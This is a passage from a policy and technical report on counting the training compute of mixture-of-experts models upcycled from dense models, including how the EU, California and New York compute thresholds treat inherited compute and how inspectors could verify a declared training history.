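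The paper defines its break-even point, D*, differently, as the number of tokens for which an MoE model trained from scratch on D* tokens matches one upcycled after D* dense tokens and trained on another D*. For a 1-billion-weight dense model D* is about 4 billion tokens, and the formula gives about 1.2 billion for a model seven times as large. Beyond that point, a new MoE model needs fewer tokens to catch up than the dense model was trained on. With a budget of 10 billion tokens, the developer in the table still does better by upcycling an existing dense model. But if no dense model exists, it is better, according to the fits, to use the whole budget to train one MoE model from scratch.

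The law covers only plain copies of full-size experts, and extrapolating it to trillions of tokens would be risky. Partial re-initialization, which Alibaba used for Qwen2-57B-A14B, may preserve more of the head start. As a rough guess, the 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP this model inherited could replace between zero and a third as much compute in MoE training. Training an equivalent model from scratch would then take between 3.8 and 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the raw total of 7.0 × 10^23.

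The same distinction matters for the savings in the Llama 3 experiment. Vavre and colleagues compare their 11,000 GPU hours with an estimated 1.6 million for training the MoE model from scratch on all of Llama 3's data. But that much training would probably produce a considerably better model than theirs, which improved on the dense model by only about 1 percentage point on average across eight benchmark scores. If an MoE model can match a dense one with a third of the FLOP, reaching their model's quality from scratch might take about a quarter of the 1.6 million hours, which is still far more than 11,000.

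### Savings when the source is already an MoE model

Inherited compute helps much more when the source model resembles the new one. In their main experiment, Dwivedi and colleagues trained a 32-expert model on 380 billion tokens, doubled the number of experts to 64, and trained the enlarged model on another 190 billion tokens. A 64-expert model trained from scratch on the same total number of tokens had almost the same error (1.308, versus 1.305 for the enlarged model) but scored slightly higher on benchmarks, averaging 53.4% versus 52.1%. When training after the expansion was extended to 380 billion tokens, the benchmark gap was only 0.3 points.

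The enlarged model took 27,888 GPU hours and the one trained from scratch took 41,328, a saving of 32%. The saving comes entirely from faster training steps with fewer experts, about 2.2 seconds with 32 experts compared with 4.2 seconds with 64. More experts mean more weights to store and update, and more communication between GPUs. A developer who already has the 32-expert model saves 67%, because the first 380 billion tokens of training are already done.

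The FLOP estimate shows no saving over the two stages combined. Both models used two experts per token throughout, and each processed 570 billion tokens with about 1 billion active weights, which took about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Raw and from-scratch-equivalent compute are therefore nearly equal in this case, and any saving from upcycling has to be measured in GPU hours.

Dwivedi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of source directly, using a smaller model that activates one expert per token. Duplicating the experts of an MoE model worked better than copying a dense model in all four settings, and the advantage grew as the target became sparser. With 1 in 32 experts active, the error was 2.808 when the source was an MoE model and 3.049 when it was dense. The model upcycled from a dense one did worse than an MoE model with half as many experts.

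### What a match adds to the estimate

An inspector who has the weights can count a model's parameters exactly. The configuration file normally lists the number of experts used per token, but the developer could have used a different number during training. The weights don't record the number of training tokens. Matching the model to an ancestor therefore gives the first term of the sum if the ancestor's size and token count are public, but D₂ remains unknown.

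The first term is also uncertain, because a match with a released model doesn't show when in that model's training the weights were copied. If Alibaba had copied Qwen2-7B halfway through its training, the inherited compute would be 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 3.2 × 10^23, and the total would be 5.4 × 10^23. Intermediate checkpoints can help date the copy, though late ones are often too similar to tell apart.

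The developer may also have copied a later version than the public one. Wei and colleagues built Skywork-MoE from an in-house version of Skywork-13B that had trained on 2 trillion tokens more than the public version's 3.2 trillion. An inspector who matched the model to the public version would count 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP and miss another 1.6 × 10^23. The inherited compute can therefore be more or less than the public ancestor's.

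Other records can supply D₂. Wei and colleagues trained Skywork-MoE on 1,536 GPUs at 690 tokens per GPU per second, or about 92 billion tokens a day. With 22 billion active weights, that is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so the run's start and end dates would be enough for a good estimate.

### Similarity as a clock

Since experts drift away from their ancestor during training, it is tempting to read D₂ from how far they have moved. If weight decay alone controlled the drift, one could rearrange the earlier estimate of the share left to get

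D₂ ≈ b · ln(1/a) / (η · λ)

where a is the source similarity, b the number of tokens per training step, η the average learning rate and λ the weight decay. For a similarity of 0.6 and a weight decay of 0.1, different but plausible settings give very different answers.

| Average learning rate | Tokens per step | Implied tokens after upcycling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 2.1 million | 36 billion |
| 0.0001 | 4.2 million | 215 billion |
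| 0.00002 | 4.2 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.00002 | 34 million | 8.7 trillion |

For a model with as many active weights as Qwen2-57B-A14B, this is 3 × 10^21 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling the weight decay would halve every figure in the last column.

Even an inspector who knew all the settings could not rely on the formula, because gradients can restore what weight decay removes. He et al. trained upcycled models on the same 110 billion tokens and ended with similarities from about 0.6 to nearly 1, depending on the learning rate. A similarity near 1 can therefore result from very little training or from a lot of training at a low learning rate. A developer can also lower the similarity without any training by adding noise, which looks much like drift.

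An expert's similarity to its original weights sets a minimum on how long it trained after upcycling. To reach a similarity of 0.6, the weights must move by at least 0.8 times their original length. AdamW typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. For weights of typical size 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0003, the change takes at least 53 steps, or about 0.2 billion tokens at 4.2 million per step. This minimum assumes that every step goes in the same direction, which never happens in practice, so it is far too low to be useful.

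Similarity is more useful for checking a developer's account. If a developer declares the ancestor, the number of tokens and all the training settings, the inspector can briefly train a copy of the ancestor with those settings and see whether its similarity to the original falls at a rate compatible with the developer's account. Two released checkpoints from the same run, with known token counts, would provide a rate without new training. A large mismatch would be a reason to ask for training logs, though it would not reveal the true number of tokens.

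### Counting too little and counting too much

The estimate can be too low. If the ancestor was itself built from an earlier model, matching only the most recent ancestor misses the compute used in the earlier stages. Comparing weights also can't detect some compute, such as that used when Alibaba ran earlier Qwen models to filter the training data for Qwen2 and write some of it.

It is just as easy to count too much. The table shows how different mistakes would change the estimate for Qwen2-57B-A14B.

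| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, each with its own active weights | 7.0 × 10^23 | – |
| Ancestor left out | 3.8 × 10^23 | −45% |
| All 11.5 trillion tokens multiplied by the MoE model's active weights | 9.8 × 10^23 | +40% |
| Ancestor added to a total that already includes it | 10.2 × 10^23 | +45% |
| All 57 billion weights used for the second stage | 18.7 × 10^23 | +165% |

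An inspector is especially at risk of counting the ancestor's training compute twice when a developer reports a single total without explaining what it covers. Before adding anything to that figure, the inspector should ask whether it is what Wei and colleagues call a cumulative cost.

When an upcycled model has several parents, any training they share should be counted only once. Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-weight dense model on 2 trillion tokens, makes four copies, trains each on another 100 billion tokens, and uses them as experts. The shared stage took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and each branch added 4.2 × 10^21, so the MoE model inherits 1.0 × 10^23. Adding the full training compute of the four parents would count the shared stage four times and give 3.5 × 10^23.

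A compute total that covers related models, such as one for a company or country, should count each training stage once. The 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP spent on Qwen2-7B belongs in the estimates for both that model and Qwen2-57B-A14B. Adding the two estimates counts it twice and gives 10.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but Alibaba spent only 7.0 × 10^23 on the pair.

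## How laws and proposed agreements count inherited compute

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York use 10^26. All three count compute beyond the final training run, but they are less clear about how to count inherited compute when a developer upcycles someone else's model.

The answers differ if, for example, a developer trains a dense model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same developer or another one then upcycles it and trains the result with a further 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although neither stage reaches 10^25 alone.

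### The EU's cumulative threshold

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop such models, or have them developed, and place them on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against cyberattacks. Under Article 51(2), the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

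Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer integrates "pre-existing model weights, for example through weight initialisation", the compute used to train those weights counts too. The paragraph containing this rule does not use the word "upcycling", but it closely fits the technique, because copying a dense network into experts is a form of weight initialization.

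If one developer carries out both stages, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies. The Commission also treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so renaming the upcycled version doesn't restart the count. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It may learn this before the second stage begins, because the planned total is already above the threshold.

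The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but bears the burden of proving that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This may be easier for an upcycled model, since its inherited dense compute often adds much less capability than the same amount of MoE training.

The rules also let providers use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If the true total is 1.2 × 10^25, an honest estimate could be as low as 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. But a provider who knows the ancestor's compute could not honestly leave it out, because that would reduce the estimate to 4 × 10^24, which is outside that margin.

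The Commission does not count the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs. If the developer in the example had distilled the dense model instead of copying its weights, the 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not count, although the compute used to generate private training data would. Lineage tests suit this distinction because they are designed to detect inherited weights, not learning from outputs.

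The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarizes the amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 and lists none that concern the 10^25 threshold.

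### When another developer upcycles the model

Under the European Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than "a third of the training compute of the original model". In the example, the second developer used half as much compute as the first, so it becomes the provider of the upcycled model.

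It is less clear whether the upcycled model then counts as one with systemic risk. The guidelines' section on modifiers covers only original models that were already in that class, which this one was not. The paragraph on inherited weights covers this case if it also applies to modifiers. Its wording does not exclude them, so the more natural reading is that the second developer must also count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

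The Commission's AI Office, which implements these rules, published a more explicit draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), three months before the final version. The draft would have required a modifier to add the original model's compute to its own if the modifier knew the figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. If the sum exceeded 10^25, the modifier would have had the duties for systemic risk. The final version's section on modifiers has no such clause.

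The omission matters most for smaller modifications. If the second stage takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, still above the threshold. If the original developer does the work, the presumption applies. If another developer does it, the modification is only 31% of the original compute, so the modifier normally does not become a provider. The original model remains below the threshold, so nobody has the duties for systemic risk.

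This gap exists for ancestors trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, any modification that brings the total over the threshold also uses more than a third of the ancestor's compute. The Commission could still close the gap in a particular case, because the one-third test is only indicative and the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

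If a modifier doesn't know its ancestor's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for an ancestor without systemic risk falls to a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The modifier with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would become a provider under this rule. Few upcycled models use close to a third of their ancestor's compute if the ancestor trained for very long. Vavre and colleagues upcycled a Llama 3 model with only about 1% of its original training compute.

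### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Upcycling followed by hundreds of billions of tokens of training would surely be a material modification.

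California's law does not cover the invented model, whoever upcycles it, because the model has only 12% of the law's compute threshold. If the example were ten times larger, the dense model would take 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the second stage 4 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. If one developer did both stages, the upcycled model would be a frontier model under the law.

If a second developer does the upcycling, the answer is probably the same, because compute is counted for the whole model, whichever developer used it. Whether the second developer is responsible for the model depends on whether it is a frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a frontier developer as one that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. The second developer trained the upcycled model, and no frontier model existed before then. It performed only a third of the training,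 but California has no counterpart to the EU's one-third test.

The law also limits the burden on small companies by reserving its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators originally proposed $100 million, and a California Assembly analysis lists the increase among several changes made to address opposition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended definition also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the original training run toward it (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version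 follows California's law in which models it covers. The two states should therefore treat upcycled models alike.

New York's first version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Above that threshold, a developer could not have avoided the law by training on a frontier model's outputs instead of copying its weights. Adopting California's definition would remove this coverage.

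The table compares the results, assuming that the EU's paragraph on inherited weights applies to modifiers and that the states count another developer's original run.

| Dense stage + upcycled stage (FLOP) | Who upcycles | EU: systemic risk presumed? | California and New York: frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 | Same developer | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 | Another developer | Yes, probably | No |
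| 8 × 10^24 + 2.5 × 10^24 | Same developer | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10^24 + 2.5 × 10^24 | Another developer | Modifier normally has no duties | No |
| 8 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 | Same developer | Yes, even before upcycling | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 | Another developer | Yes | Yes, probably |

### Should thresholds be lower for reused models?

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue that developers can use existing models to stay below compute thresholds without giving up capability. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines and California's law existed, so they analyzed the text of the AI Act, a 2023 US executive order and an earlier, vetoed California bill.

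Upcycling is a form of what the paper calls model expansion, in which a developer uses a smaller model's trained weights to start a larger one. The paper describes two loopholes. In one, the compute for each stage is below the threshold but the total is above it, as in the invented case. The paper said the word "cumulative" in the AI Act probably closed this loophole, and the guidelines have since supported that reading. The vetoed California bill would have left it open, because it counted modifications only if the starting model was already above the threshold.

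The other loophole remains even if regulators add up the compute from both stages. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed, expanding a small model reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance by 20% to 76%. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold and still match the performance of a model above it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the EU threshold for expanded models from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

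Lowering the threshold for models upcycled from a dense model would often correct in the wrong direction, because a raw compute total that includes the ancestor already tends to overstate the model's capability. A lower threshold would make sense under a rule that ignores the ancestor, or for expansion methods that save compute over both stages combined, but not as a general addition to a rule that already counts all the compute.

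Their proposal for distillation and related techniques is more drastic. They estimate that learning from an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, so they would lower the threshold by the same factor. Alternatively, they would regulate every model whose teacher was above the threshold. This would also cover a developer that trains a very large model, never releases it and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. The Commission chose not to count the teacher's training, so this loophole remains in the EU.

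There is a good argument for counting all inherited compute, at least when it comes from copied weights. The AI Office pointed out in its draft that an ancestor below the threshold has never had to undergo a systemic-risk assessment. If a modifier pushes the total over the threshold without taking on that duty, nobody will assess the resulting model. Counting everything also prevents two cooperating companies from avoiding the rules by splitting the training between them.

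The main argument against counting all inherited compute is that it would burden small developers. Suppose a company releases an open model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a small firm fine-tunes it with 1.5 × 10^23. If only the total counted, the small firm would become responsible for a systemic-risk model after contributing about 1.5% of its compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third test on these grounds, as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

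Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the US count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of that compute, and when they wrote, one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. They calculate that 14.4% more training lowers a model's error by about 2%, roughly the smallest reliably detectable improvement. At the frontier, that much training would cost over $15 million, so the rule would rarely affect individuals or small organizations.

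A 15% test would work better than the EU's one-third test for upcycled models. It would cover the modifier with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and still exempt the small firm. The gap would shrink to include only ancestors trained with between 8.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. But the extra 2% improvement comes from a scaling law for dense models, so 15% may not be the right figure for upcycling.

### Checking a declared training history

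All these rules depend on what developers declare. A provider that notifies the European Commission must report its compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. One accepted method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Chip records can support such an estimate, but the records from an upcycling run cover only the second stage of training. In the invented case, an inspector could confirm every entry in those records and still miss two thirds of the compute.

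An international limit on training would face the same problem, with less trust between the parties. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records detailed enough to prove to inspectors how training had produced those weights, and governments would track chips to prevent secret stockpiles. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents methods for a developer to prove which data produced a model. These methods could also verify the amount of compute.

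If a developer declares that training began from random weights, an inspector can check this by regenerating them from the declared random seed. An upcycled model begins from trained weights, so the developer would need to supply the ancestor's training record as well as the model's own. The ancestor's record may belong to another company or country, or date from before monitoring began.

A weight match is most useful when a developer hasn't declared the ancestor. If the second developer declares a model trained from scratch with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model's experts match the dense model, the declared history is wrong and the total may be 120% of the EU threshold instead of 40%. The match doesn't prove that the model crossed the threshold, because the developer may have copied an early checkpoint. The total exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if the ancestor had completed more than three quarters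 of its training when it was copied.

This comparison requires access to both models' weights, or at least to a suitable fingerprint of the ancestor. Access is easy when both models are open, but a company may refuse to show its weights to a foreign inspector, and an ancestor that was never released may be unavailable. The inspector could then use only sibling similarity.

In its guidelines, the Commission does not ask providers to compare weights. A regulator could still use a match as a reason to request training logs, and the Commission has the power to request information, according to BioDiritto. The regulator would then have to establish from the logs which checkpoint the developer copied and how long the second stage lasted.
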